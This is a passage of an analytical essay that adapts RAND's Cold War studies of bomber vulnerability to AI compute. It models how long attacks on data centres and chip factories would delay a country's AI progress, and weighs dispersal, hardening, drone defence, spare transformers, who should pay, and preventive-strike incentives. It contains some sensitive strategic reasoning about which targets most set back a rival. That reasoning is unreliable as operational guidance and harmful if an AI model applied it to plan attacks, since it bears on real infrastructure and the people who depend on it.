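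The same arithmetic gives a different result for bombers because a nuclear war would have been over quickly. A bomber force that doubled every year would grow by only about 1 per cent in a week, and the aircraft factories might not survive that long. RAND could therefore treat the number of bombers as fixed on the day of the attack. Developing an AI model takes months or years, long enough for new chips to arrive. AI that an army is using during a battle is more like the bombers, because next year's chips would arrive too late to help.

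### Cutting off the supply of chips

An attacker who wants a longer delay has to stop replacement chips from being made. Only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips or assemble them into finished processors. The model's author estimates that destroying them would remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years, even if the companies that supply their machines and memory chips escaped damage.

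If only a share s of the planned additions arrives, d in the formula becomes d/s. If s is a tenth, a country that has lost 90 per cent of its compute needs about 3.3 years to recover instead of 11 months, and one that has lost half needs about 2.6 years instead of 7 months.

The best target also depends on how close the country is to its goal. The table uses the same simple arithmetic, assumes that the planned stock doubles every year, and shows how much later the country gets the compute it needs.

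| When the attack comes | 90 per cent of compute destroyed | Chip supply cut by 90 per cent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the country would have had enough compute | 2 months | 38 months | 40 months |
| Two years before | 4 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| One year before | 6 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| Just as it has enough | 11 months | No delay | 40 months |

Early on, most of the compute the country needs does not exist yet, so attacking the chip factories sets the country back far more than attacking the data centres. Once the chips are installed, destroying the factories achieves nothing, and the attacker has to attack the data centres.

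The supply figures assume that production stays at a tenth of the plan until the country catches up, which takes about six years in the top row. If the factories returned to full planned output after three years, the 38 months would fall to about 10. The time needed to rebuild a chip factory is therefore one of the most important numbers in the calculation, and probably one of the hardest to estimate, because nobody has had to replace an advanced one after an attack.

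The strike-delay model also includes software, so it is more detailed, but its results follow much the same pattern. The longest delay from attacking the supply chain alone is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centres alone. Attacking both adds little to the longest delay, but a combined attack remains effective much later in the country's progress towards its goal.

In the most extreme version, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the existing compute and then 90 per cent of whatever the country installs each month. The factories are also gone, so most of the planned chips are never made, and most of those that are made are soon destroyed. This version causes the longest delays.

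The author sums up the results as a delay of roughly one to five years. No combination of attacks in the last year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years. On these figures, attacks could slow a country determined to continue but could not stop it.

### Pooling what is left

A government could respond by giving most of the surviving compute to its leading AI company. In the model, this company receives 90 per cent of the compute that survives and 90 per cent of what the country builds afterwards. It also stops serving customers, which had used 37 per cent of its compute, and puts all its compute into research.

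In this example, the company starts with an invented share of 20 of the country's 100 units of compute. It uses 37 per cent of these to serve customers, which leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack then destroys 80 of the 100 units. If every owner loses the same proportion and nothing else changes, the company has about 2.5 units left for research. If the government pools the surviving compute, 18 units are available for research, which is more than before the attack. Research would have less compute than before only if the attack destroyed more than 86 per cent of the country's total.

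In the strike-delay model, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. If the attacker hits only the factories, the leading company can even end up ahead of where it would have been without the attack. For instance, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the American government into pooling resources when it would not otherwise have tried to.

This result is probably too favourable to the defender, because in the case described the surviving chips are pooled in the same month as the attack. Those chips would be in many places, on different networks, and held by companies with their own software. Engineers could use them fairly easily for experiments, or to run many copies of an AI researcher, but a large training run needs chips that work closely together. RAND had found a similar problem with SAC's bombers, many of which could escape an attack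 and still be of no use for days.

Pooling also helps only a country that has not already done it. A government that believed superintelligence was close enough to fight over might well have put its compute under one project beforehand. The author thinks the fears behind such an attack would also push governments towards nationalisation. A country that had already pooled its compute would lack this reserve, so an attack would set it back further.

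### How much depends on the forecasts

The model includes several kinds of attack, but its baseline for compute growth comes from a single forecast. The recovery formula shows how much relying on one forecast matters.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Recovery after losing half | Recovery after losing 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50 per cent | 12 months | 19 months |
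| Doubling | 7 months | 11 months |
| Tripling | 4 months | 7 months |

Recent growth has been towards the bottom of the table. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest single site had doubled every seven months, although the largest site can grow faster than the total across all sites. If shortages of electricity or money slowed growth, destroyed compute would take much longer to replace.

However, the top row probably overstates the danger, because many new chips in a mature industry replace worn-out ones and do not show up as growth. If chips lasted five years and the total stayed constant, factories would still make a fifth of the stock every year.

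The assumption that planned additions continue after an attack is more doubtful. The author expects private investors and insurers to be reluctant to pay for data centres that an enemy has just shown it can destroy. The results therefore apply to a country whose government makes up any shortfall and keeps to the original schedule, and a country that did less would lose more time.

The forecasts of software progress matter at least as much. The author expects hardware growth to multiply compute by at most about a thousand by 2030, and better software to supply the rest of the growth in effective compute. Strikes cannot undo software improvements that researchers have already made. The conclusion that no attack can stop a determined country also assumes that AI systems will speed up AI research, so that even a small surviving stock of compute produces rapid gains. If AI speeds up research less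 than assumed, physical compute matters more and strikes cause longer delays.

The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides one rough outside check, estimating that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years of progress. A country that lost 90 per cent of its compute would have a tenth of what it had planned, so by this rule it would fall one to two years behind if the gap stayed that wide. This is at the lower end of the model's range. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the rule is an informed guess and describes a steady gap between two countries at peace.

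### How RAND's calculation differed

The strike-delay model differs most from RAND's studies in how it sets the share of compute destroyed. The author assumes a share of 50 or 90 per cent and calculates the resulting delay, whereas RAND had to calculate the share by working out whether a particular raid could succeed.

In the hypothetical 1956 attack by 148 bombers, for example, RAND counted 35 places in the United States that held most of SAC's vital equipment and nuclear weapons. It assigned three to eight bombers to each target, depending on the target's defences and how hard it was to destroy. It then allowed for breakdowns, aircraft shot down, navigation errors and bombs that failed to explode. That left 102 bombs over their targets, enough to destroy 95 per cent of SAC's aircraft.

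The team also considered what would happen if the attackers were unlucky and someone detected their bombers four hours early. Most of SAC's aircraft would escape, but the attackers could send another 100 bombers against the airfields where those aircraft had landed. RAND complained that official war games assumed there would be warning, and the same complaint would apply to a model that assumes what share of the compute is lost.

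The strike-delay model's graphs show the effect of losing a given percentage of compute, however many targets that takes. Its author acknowledges this gap, expects an attack to involve several dozen targets, including chip factories, and notes that each target might need several hits. Such an attack on a nuclear power would be extremely difficult. The author thinks China could hardly manage it against the United States, which has more sites and lies far from China's forces. China would also damage its own chip supply, since it still depends heavily on foreign chips.

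Several dozen sites may be too low an estimate for the largest attacks. If three-quarters of the world's AI compute is American, 90 per cent of American compute is about two-thirds of the world total, which is more than the 45 per cent that Epoch AI attributes to all 99 of its sites. Epoch's margin of error is wide enough that the true number of sites could be smaller, and future compute may be more concentrated. But at present, destroying 90 per cent of American compute looks more like a long bombing campaign than a single surprise raid.

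This weakness does limited harm to the model's main conclusion. RAND used low estimates of Soviet strength and optimistic estimates of American defences, so that its warning would hold even if it had misjudged either. Assuming that the attack succeeds has a similar effect in the strike-delay model. If destroying 90 per cent of a country's compute only delays it, destroying 40 per cent will delay it less. The assumption that the country rebuilds on schedule, however, makes the conclusion easier to reach.

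RAND also tracked several elements at risk separately. In its hypothetical 1961 raid by 300 bombers, SAC kept slightly more than 30 per cent of its bombers but only about 10 per cent of its fuel systems and spare bombs, and it lost most of its vital personnel. Counting bombers alone would have made the outcome look better than it was. The strike-delay model counts compute as one quantity, so it cannot show what happens when a site keeps its chips but loses its power supply.

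### A model with more than one bottleneck

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) comes closer to RAND on this last point. It examines how far a country controls its own AI, and how two rival countries might build up their own resources or damage each other's. The model covers AI chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. It works at the scale of a cabinet of chips, a data centre and a whole country.

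The model is a diagram of causes and effects. As a country's AI industry grows, it needs more of each resource. A shortage leads to investment, which adds capacity after a delay. If the new capacity comes too late, the industry stops growing and demand falls. The delays differ between resources, so a country with plenty of chips may be unable to use them for lack of water or electricity. A rival can worsen any of these shortages by physical attack or by other means, such as cyberattacks, economic pressure and encouraging local opposition to data centres.

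Recovery depends on how long each component takes to replace. Suppose an attack destroys 20 per cent of a site's chips and 60 per cent of its power supply. The site can then run at only 40 per cent of its old capacity, because there is not enough power for all the surviving chips. If new chips arrive in six months and new transformers take two years, the new chips will sit idle for 18 months. An analyst who counted only the chips would estimate a 20 per cent loss of capacity and recovery within six months.

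Clancy and Naugle do not estimate how much compute would survive an attack. Their diagram shows which quantities affect each other and in which direction, but not by how much, and it does not represent any particular attack. They leave out improvements in chip manufacturing, training methods and data-centre design, although the strike-delay model suggests that more efficient software may matter as much as the hardware. The diagram also omits poisoned training data, tampering with the chip supply, and the costs of taking water and power away from other users. They describe the model as preliminary and plan to turn it into a numerical simulation.

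They also expect growth in a country's AI resources to level off as it reaches physical limits, which is when the recovery formula gives its longest times. Combining the two models would therefore be useful. The strike-delay model has numbers for growth and software but covers only one resource, while the diagram covers several resources but has no numbers.

### What a RAND-style study of compute would look like

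RAND described its 1956 report as a study of "how best to spend whatever budget is chosen". Neither model covers that question. The strike-delay model shows what an attacker could gain, but it does not compare ways of arranging the same compute before the attack.

Such a comparison needs a fixed task. For a training project, the task might be to finish a run of a certain size within six months of an attack. For inference, it might be to keep hospitals, banks and the armed forces supplied from the first hour. The two tasks could favour different arrangements. A training project can tolerate a month without power if its chips survive. A bank can't go that long without service, but it may need only a small share of the chips, in almost any location.

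The analyst would then give every layout the same budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this budget buys either 100 units of compute at four large sites or 90 units at 18 small ones, because small sites cost more per chip. The task needs 40 units after the attack. For simplicity, each site the attacker hits stops working entirely.

| Sites the attacker can hit | Left with four large sites | Left with 18 small sites |
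|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 70 |
| 12 | 0 | 30 |

The large sites are better if there is no attack, and good enough if the attacker can hit only two of them. The small sites can still do the task after four hits, but not after twelve. To choose between them, the owner has to decide which attacks are worth preparing for and compare the cost per survivor (total spending divided by the number of units still usable).

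The estimate must also let the attacker adapt. If twelve of the small sites depend on two large substations, he can attack the substations instead, which leaves 30 units after only two hits and makes the small sites do worse than the large ones. RAND's analysts redesigned the attack for each new defence in much this way. A study that tested every layout against the same attack would tend to favour whichever layout best withstood that particular attack.

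The threats considered would have to include sabotage by a few employees, cyberattacks, small drones, long-range missiles and the loss of chip imports. Sites that are far enough apart to limit the damage from one weapon may be too close together for another. In 1956 the Air Force planned to put its first 120 intercontinental missiles in three large complexes. The missiles within each complex were miles apart, but RAND calculated that 24 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 per cent of them, because an unsheltered missile could not survive a one-megaton explosion up to seven nautical miles (13 kilometres) away. Drones carrying a few dozen kilograms of explosive would have to hit each American missile individually.

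RAND plotted the damage to SAC against the number of Soviet missiles, with separate curves for three combinations of accuracy and explosive power. The Soviet Union would have needed 200 to 300 of the least accurate missiles to destroy or damage most of SAC's aircraft, but fewer than 100 of the better ones. A single estimate of survival would hide such differences. A study of compute could include similar curves for the capacity left after a day, three months and a year, since the best layout for the first day may not be the best for the year.

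Much of the information needed for such an estimate is not public. Data-centre owners know how long their repairs take, which spare parts they hold and which sites share a power line, but they have good reasons to keep these details secret. There is also very little evidence on how much damage different weapons do to racks of AI chips. RAND could ask the Air Force how SAC worked, and a team studying compute would need similar help from chip makers, power companies and data-centre owners. A government may already have commissioned such a study in secret, as the US Air Force did in 1951.

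## Which protective measures work for compute

An analyst can judge RAND's measures one at a time without a full survival estimate. Data-centre owners can evacuate the model weights and some of the work but not the chips, so they must rely more on the methods that RAND ranked below evacuation. Attacks in the Gulf and in Russia during 2026 give some evidence of how well these methods work.

### Evacuation and warning

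In October 2026 the United States moved B-1 bombers out of the United Kingdom. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* contrasts the bombers with data centres, which cannot move and are hard to conceal. The data can be moved if someone copies it in time, and most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf resumed work elsewhere.

Warning is worth much less to an AI developer than it was to SAC, because the copies have to exist before the attack. If a developer sends a copy of a half-trained model to another site every hour, an attack without warning destroys at most an hour of training. If a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion and lasts five years, that hour is worth about $870,000. Perfect warning would save at most that much work, and the $38 billion of equipment would still be there when the attack came. For SAC, adequate warning cut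 the expected loss of medium bombers from about 80 per cent to less than 20 per cent.

Warning still saves lives, since the staff can leave. It also gives air defences time to get ready and operators time to send users' traffic to other sites. Operators can easily switch the traffic back if the alarm is false, so it makes sense to act on weak evidence, as RAND wanted SAC to do.

Sending users to other sites only works if those sites have room. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace any they lose, particularly in wartime. Laws may also prevent this, because some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. A small country that keeps every copy at home could lose them all in one war. In March, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts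 expected businesses to store data in more places, with Europe gaining, and thought the UAE might look abroad for sites.

Two attacks in October 2026 are only weak evidence for the value of backup sites. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and people across the country had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. A few days later Ukraine hit a data centre of Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, which said that all its systems were working normally. Sberbank may have had good backups, but it probably didn't need them, because the site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

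### Dispersal and training across several sites

Inference is easy to spread over many sites. Training is harder, because in the usual method each site works on part of a batch of data, and the sites must then exchange their proposed changes to the weights before starting the next batch. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, two sites would each have to send two terabytes after every batch.

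If each training step takes ten seconds of computing, a link of one terabit per second would need another 16 seconds to exchange the data between sites. The chips would be idle for more than half the time unless engineers could overlap the computing and the exchange. A link of 100 terabits per second would need less than a fifth of a second. Dispersed training is therefore possible, but it requires paying for a very large amount of fibre.

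The biggest companies have been willing to pay to spread a training run over several sites. Google said in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network linking its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 1,100 kilometres apart, so that it could train a single model across both.

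A cheaper approach is to exchange results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains alone for about 500 steps before the groups combine their changes. In the example above, the one-terabit link would then be busy for 16 seconds every 83 minutes. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model on machines on three continents. It reported keeping the chips busy 83 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent when all the machines were in the United States. The model had ten billion weights, a hundredth as many as the one in the example, so this is weak evidence about the largest models.

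Splitting a training run across several sites makes it safer only if the remaining sites can carry on when one is lost. If four sites have to exchange results at every step, an attack on any one of them stops all four. If the other three can then resume from a saved copy, the remaining work takes about a third longer. Training methods that rarely exchange results are well suited to this, because a group of chips can drop out and rejoin later, as some of Prime Intellect's machines did during its run.

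The UAE is the clearest case of a government reconsidering whether to concentrate compute at one site. It had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles (26 square kilometres) of Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead at the original site with some added protection. Reuters could not find out how the change would affect costs or timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

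Dispersal of this kind does less against drones than it did against atomic bombs, because a drone damages perhaps one building, whether the next is 100 metres or 100 kilometres away. Its main benefit is that one failure of power, cooling or the network no longer shuts down every site. It also makes air defence more expensive, because launchers that could cover one campus cannot cover ten sites spread over a country. If the UAE built ten 500-megawatt sites, each would still cost about $19 billion at Epoch AI's prices, enough to attract an attacker.

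Dispersal over longer distances is more useful, since it can put some compute beyond a particular enemy's range. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) want governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centres will be in their home countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. RAND had found distance much less helpful, because Soviet bombers needed to reach a base only once. Drones and short-range missiles cannot cross an ocean, although agents can carry small drones to the target, as Ukrainian agents did in 2025.

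Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, argues that the danger in the Gulf does not justify moving AI work to safer places. But the risk remains. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### Hardening

RAND's shelters were effective against early missiles because those missiles would usually miss by miles. A small drone typically lands within a couple of metres of its aiming point. With an invented error of 2 metres and an invented lethal radius of 5 metres, RAND's formula gives a 99 per cent chance of destroying the target. The lethal radius would have to shrink to about 40 centimetres to bring that chance below 3 per cent. The roof would therefore have to survive an almost direct hit, and making it only slightly stronger would achieve very little.

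A direct hit from a drone is much easier to survive than a nuclear explosion. Thick concrete can stop a small charge, and a net can catch the drone or set it off a few metres from the wall. Protecting a data centre against a ballistic missile with half a tonne of explosive probably means building it underground. Reuters notes that some data centres in the United States, China and Europe already occupy disused mines, Cold War bunkers or caves.

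Putting the chips underground would still leave much of the cooling and grid equipment exposed. A one-gigawatt site gives off about a gigawatt of heat, and most of the equipment that releases it has to be in the open air, as does much of the grid connection. If an owner sheltered only the chips, the most expensive equipment could survive an attack but be unusable for months. Sheltering the chips would save a lot of money only if the equipment outside could be replaced quickly.

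Russia has gone furthest in recommending protection for existing sites. In October 2026 its digital ministry sent operators recommendations that include nets, signal jammers, camouflage and underground construction. TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026), which draws on the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the ministry divides data centres into strategic, economic and corporate sites. By September, some data centres were already strengthening the defences around equipment outside their buildings, according to the head of one hosting company cited in Antoniuk's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026).

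Camouflage is probably the least useful item on the Russian list for a large AI site. Epoch AI can find such sites in commercial satellite images, and a government can presumably do better. When Iran threatened Stargate UAE in April, it published a video with a map purportedly showing the location. Paint and netting might still confuse a drone's camera in the last few seconds of flight.

Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defences are all costly and may not be reliable against repeated swarms of cheap drones or the loss of outside power. Protecting only the site, for example with a stronger roof, will not keep the chips running if an attacker cuts off the electricity from farther away.

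### Active defence

RAND distrusted active defence because the attacker decided how many aircraft to send and one atomic bomb could wreck a base. Suppose a data centre's defences stop 90 per cent of incoming drones and an enemy sends 30. There is a 96 per cent chance that at least one gets through, so defences this good would be nearly useless against atomic bombs. But on average only three drones get through, and if each damages one building, the owner loses about a tenth as much as without defences.

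Active defence is therefore a better choice for data centres facing small drones than it was for SAC. Manufacturers say a counter-drone system costs from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a few million, depending on the site. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of a large AI data centre, though the cheaper systems may do little more than detect and jam drones. Jamming does not work against a drone that steers itself or is controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Stopping ballistic missiles requires far more expensive interceptors, at about $4 million each for the American Patriot. Debris from a successful interception can also do some harm. Dubai's government said in April that shrapnel from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle data centre.

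In many countries a data centre's owner is not allowed to shoot down drones. Forbes' *Nakon vojnih ciljeva, oni su sljedeći na meti* notes that American rules do not currently let private operators destroy them. Jamming drones can also interfere with the radar, radio and satellite navigation of passing aircraft. On 9 November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on how to test and deploy counter-drone equipment. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration will assess the risk of each proposed system and can close airspace if necessary. The departments did not publish the agreement's text, so it is unclear how much it will help private sites.

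European governments are considering giving utilities and other infrastructure companies more authority to bring down drones, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). Officials worry about attacks that could leave millions of people without electricity.

Private companies would need more than legal permission to run their own air defences. Russia recently relaxed its ban on private companies buying and using air-defence equipment, but Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, said these companies have no specialists who know how to run it. He was speaking in *ЦОДы под прицелом*, published by the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru, and compared data centres with oil refineries, which are just as exposed. A company that opens fire near an airport also needs to know which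 aircraft are friendly, and usually only the state can tell it.

### Recuperation and spare parts

R-266 advised SAC to stock cheap aircraft parts. The nearest equivalent at a data centre is probably the large transformer. Transformers rarely fail, so owners have little reason to keep many spares, but a new one can take years to arrive.

The comparison can be put in numbers. Suppose a one-gigawatt site needs ten large transformers at $5 million each, a rough guess, and that a full set of spares would save two years of waiting. At $38 billion over five years, a month of the site's time is worth about $630 million, so two years are worth about $15 billion. The owner would have had to buy replacements after the attack anyway. Buying the spares early therefore pays if the chance of losing the transformers is greater than

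50 ÷ (50 + 15,200), or about 0.3 per cent,

with both amounts in millions of dollars. This assumes that the chips survive and that nothing else keeps the site closed.

A full second set of chips would cost up to $26 billion and might save nine months, worth about $5.7 billion. By the same calculation, it would be worth buying only if the chance of losing the first set were above 82 per cent. The true threshold is probably higher, because the stored chips would soon be out of date. R-266's advice therefore applies well to transformers, pumps and switchgear, but hardly at all to the chips, which are the most valuable equipment on the site.

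For a country that cannot buy new chips, replacing lost ones might take years instead of months, so even old spares could be worth keeping. The Yandex sites that Ukraine hit housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, an American design from 2020 that export controls make hard for Russia to replace.

Factories are already behind on transformer orders, so each spare kept in a warehouse may delay someone else's power station or data centre. Stocking bomb-bay doors did not have this drawback. Owners who shared a reserve would need fewer spares, since an enemy is unlikely to hit every site at once, but they would have to agree on standard designs. Some owners also plan to generate their own power on site, which makes them less dependent on the grid but adds gas turbines to the equipment that takes years to replace.

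Governments can help by increasing production of grid equipment. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that President Trump issued two orders in April 2026 covering grid equipment and large energy projects. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government pay to expand industries needed for national defence. More factories would speed up repairs after an attack and construction in peacetime, so this is one of the few protective measures that pay for themselves even if nobody attacks.

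### What protection is worth to the owner

In R-266's comparison of overseas bases, protection raised the cost of each bomber by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent, so it must have doubled the fraction that survived. Suppose the same package for data centres raises the fraction of compute that survives an attack from 0.25 to 0.5, and an owner can afford either 130 units of unprotected compute or 100 units of protected compute. After an attack, the owner would have 32.5 units left without protection and 50 with it.

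| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 130 | 100 |
| Units left if nobody attacks | 130 | 100 |
| Units left after an attack | 32.5 | 50 |

SAC's planners could decide from the bottom row, because the bombers were there to retaliate and the force left after an attack was what mattered. A surviving force of 50 is better than one of 32.5, so by that measure protection is worth buying even if it nearly doubles the cost of each unit.

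A commercial owner earns its money in peacetime. Protection leaves the owner with 30 fewer units of capacity if there is no attack and 17.5 more if there is one. If p is the chance of an attack during the life of the site, protection is worthwhile when 17.5p is greater than 30(1 − p), which requires p to be above 63 per cent. An owner who thought an attack was that likely would probably build somewhere else.

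More generally, let x be the extra cost of protection as a share of the basic cost, s the survival fraction without protection and t the survival fraction with it. Protection pays if

p > x / (x + t − (1 + x)s).

The table gives the break-even chance of attack for an unprotected survival fraction of 0.25.

| Extra cost of protection | If half survives | If 90 per cent survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 17 per cent | 7 per cent |
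| 10 per cent | 31 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 63 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 71 per cent |

Cheap measures are worth buying even when the risk of attack is fairly modest, but expensive ones hardly ever are. An ordinary commercial owner should not expect to recover the cost of a package that doubled the price of a site, even if it saved 90 per cent of the site, unless an attack was far more likely than not. Very expensive protection might make sense for a small site with military data, and Emirati officials are considering putting their most sensitive facilities inside mountains.

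The formula assumes that every attack comes on the first day of the site's life. If the attack comes halfway through, the owner has already earned half the return, so the break-even chance doubles. For the cheapest package in the table, the break-even chance rises from 17 to 35 per cent if half the site survives. But compute would probably be scarce after an attack on several sites, so whatever survived could earn more than before.

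Roman Khustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, told Kommersant that nets, barriers, sensors and backup connections might add 5 to 10 per cent to a site's cost. He thought this was nothing compared with losing 87 per cent of the site's value and several months of work, but his comparison leaves out the chance of an attack. Protection that worked perfectly would pay for itself if that chance were about 5 to 10 per cent. If it prevented only half the loss, the chance would have to be 10 to 19 per cent.

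Large Russian sites probably meet that test. Antoniuk reports 181 data centres in Russia, and TechRadar counts five attacks in October 2026. That is nearly 3 per cent in one month, or about 28 per cent over a year if the rate continued. Ukraine seems to prefer the biggest sites, so their risk is higher than average. A single month is poor evidence for a forecast, but cheap protection would still be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

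No foreign state has attacked a data centre in the United States with drones or missiles. An American owner might reasonably put the chance of such an attack over a site's life at 1 or 2 per cent. At that probability, only very cheap measures are worth their cost, such as spare transformers and copies of the model weights.

### Who should pay

The owner's calculation leaves out losses to everyone else. If a data centre fails during a war, banks may be unable to process payments and the armed forces may lose software they need. If each unit surviving an attack is worth five times as much to the country as it is to the owner in peacetime, the break-even chance falls from 63 per cent to 26 per cent for the 30 per cent package, and from 17 per cent to 4 per cent for the 5 per cent package.

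If the actual chance of attack is 10 per cent, the cheaper package would be worth buying for the country but not for the owner. Because the owner gets some of the benefit, with these numbers a government subsidy of a little under half the extra cost would be enough.

There are good reasons to make owners pay most of the cost. They choose where to build and how much to put in one place, and if taxpayers covered the risk, companies would have less reason to avoid dangerous locations or enormous campuses. An insurer could in theory charge more for exposed sites, but Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher told Forbes that nearly all data-centre policies exclude war damage. The owner therefore bears the loss of the site, but only part of its customers' losses. Amazon's refunds for March were an estimated $150 million, probably much less than its customers lost. Lenders could also insist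 on protection, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), they made more than $178 billion in credit deals with data centres in 2025.

The case for public money is strongest for active defence. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that technology companies have no armies or air defences, and no intelligence service on the scale of a government's. Iran also attacked Amazon's sites because of a war that Amazon had not started. It seems reasonable for governments to pay for air defence and for owners to pay for strong buildings, backup copies and spare parts, with subsidies where the country needs more protection than the owner would choose. In return, the government could ask for a share of a subsidised site's capacity in an emergency.

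Russia is using the threat of a takeover to compel operators to protect their sites. A decree that President Putin signed in August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it properly, including against drones. This gives owners a strong reason to spend, but it does not provide the money or the specialists. How to get owners to spend matters less in the UAE, because the president's brother is both the national security adviser and the head of the group that controls G42. The government is designing the air defences and the data centres together.

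In the United States, nobody is clearly in charge of protecting data centres. A House subcommittee held a hearing in April 2026 on whether they should have their own designation as critical infrastructure. Skopenow (2026), a company that sells security software, reports that witnesses could not name any single federal agency responsible for understanding the risks or leading the response to an attack. In November, Rajic (2026) was still urging policymakers to consider how to protect the buildings, in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*.

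Designating data centres as critical infrastructure might settle who is responsible, but *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) points out that legal status alone offers no protection against long-range weapons. India already gives this status to data centres with sensitive work. The Gulf states had not classed data centres as strategic facilities when Iran attacked them. Amazon then asked the UAE and Bahrain for stronger defences, according to *Middle East*, the Slovak news site Statement's summary of CNBC reporting.

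Companies that build data centres abroad may also shift some of the cost of protecting them to their own government. Brookings warns that if slow-to-replace training clusters become concentrated overseas, the United States may have to make new commitments to defend them. American air defences were already short of interceptors during the war with Iran, and a battery guarding a data centre in the Gulf cannot also guard an air base.

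## Does concentrated compute invite a surprise attack?

Wohlstetter thought SAC's exposed bombers invited attack because an enemy who destroyed them would escape their retaliation. An enemy who destroyed every AI data centre in the United States would still face about 400 nuclear missiles in silos and several missile submarines at sea. Destroying China's data centres would likewise leave its some 600 nuclear warheads, which are on lorries, in silos and on submarines. But a government might want to destroy a rival's compute for fear of what the rival could do with it a few years later.

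### Data centres in place of bombers

The force left after an attack is still what deters the attacker, and an attack on data centres would leave the rival's whole nuclear arsenal intact. Even a perfect attack would therefore not meet Wohlstetter's condition that the surviving weapons might do no more damage than the attacker could accept. Wohlstetter also assumed that the attacker could destroy most of his target with little warning, which is doubtful for American or Chinese compute. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

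The remaining claims are that waiting may sometimes look more dangerous than attacking, and that leaders will choose the smaller risk. In Ellsberg's formula, attacking is the better choice if q, the probability a country assigns to being struck first, exceeds the critical risk, (W − F)/(W − S). Here W is the value of peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. The table again uses invented values, with W set to 0.

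| What a first strike would destroy | F | S | Attack pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected bombers | −20 | −100 | 0.20 |
| Data centres, if the rival replies with its full nuclear force | −95 | −100 | 0.95 |
| Data centres, if each side attacks only the other's data centres | −30 | −30 | 1.00 |

In the second row, striking first is hardly better than being struck. The last row covers the case where the rival holds back, which might well happen, since few governments would start a nuclear war over ruined computers. Striking first still makes the attacker no safer, because destroying the rival's data centres leaves intact the missiles that would hit the attacker's own data centres in reply.

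Limited sabotage has the same flaw. Suppose a country sees a 20 per cent chance of nuclear attack and is considering sabotaging its rival's data centres. It values a nuclear attack at −100 and the consequences of sabotage at −10. If it waits, its expected value is 0.2 × −100, or −20. If it sabotages the data centres, the rival still has its missiles, so the expected value is −20 plus 0.8 × −10, or −28. The sabotage may also make the rival angrier.

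### Fear of losing the race

A preventive attack benefits the attacker whenever W falls below F, regardless of q. The usual worry with AI is that a rival's lead will become irreversible.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm the others, and that a country that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so other states' survival is at risk in both cases. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

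The motive can be put in numbers. Suppose a government values a nuclear war at −100 and permanent domination by its rival at −80. It sees no chance of being attacked soon, but a 50 per cent chance that the rival's lead in AI will end in domination, so W is −40. Destroying much of the rival's compute would cut that chance to 20 per cent and bring reprisals that cost 10. If e is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, then

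F = −100e + (1 − e)(−10 − 0.2 × 80)

With e at 10 per cent, F is about −33, which is better than −40, so attacking is the better choice even though q is zero. This is no longer true once e rises above about 19 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes with the government's beliefs.

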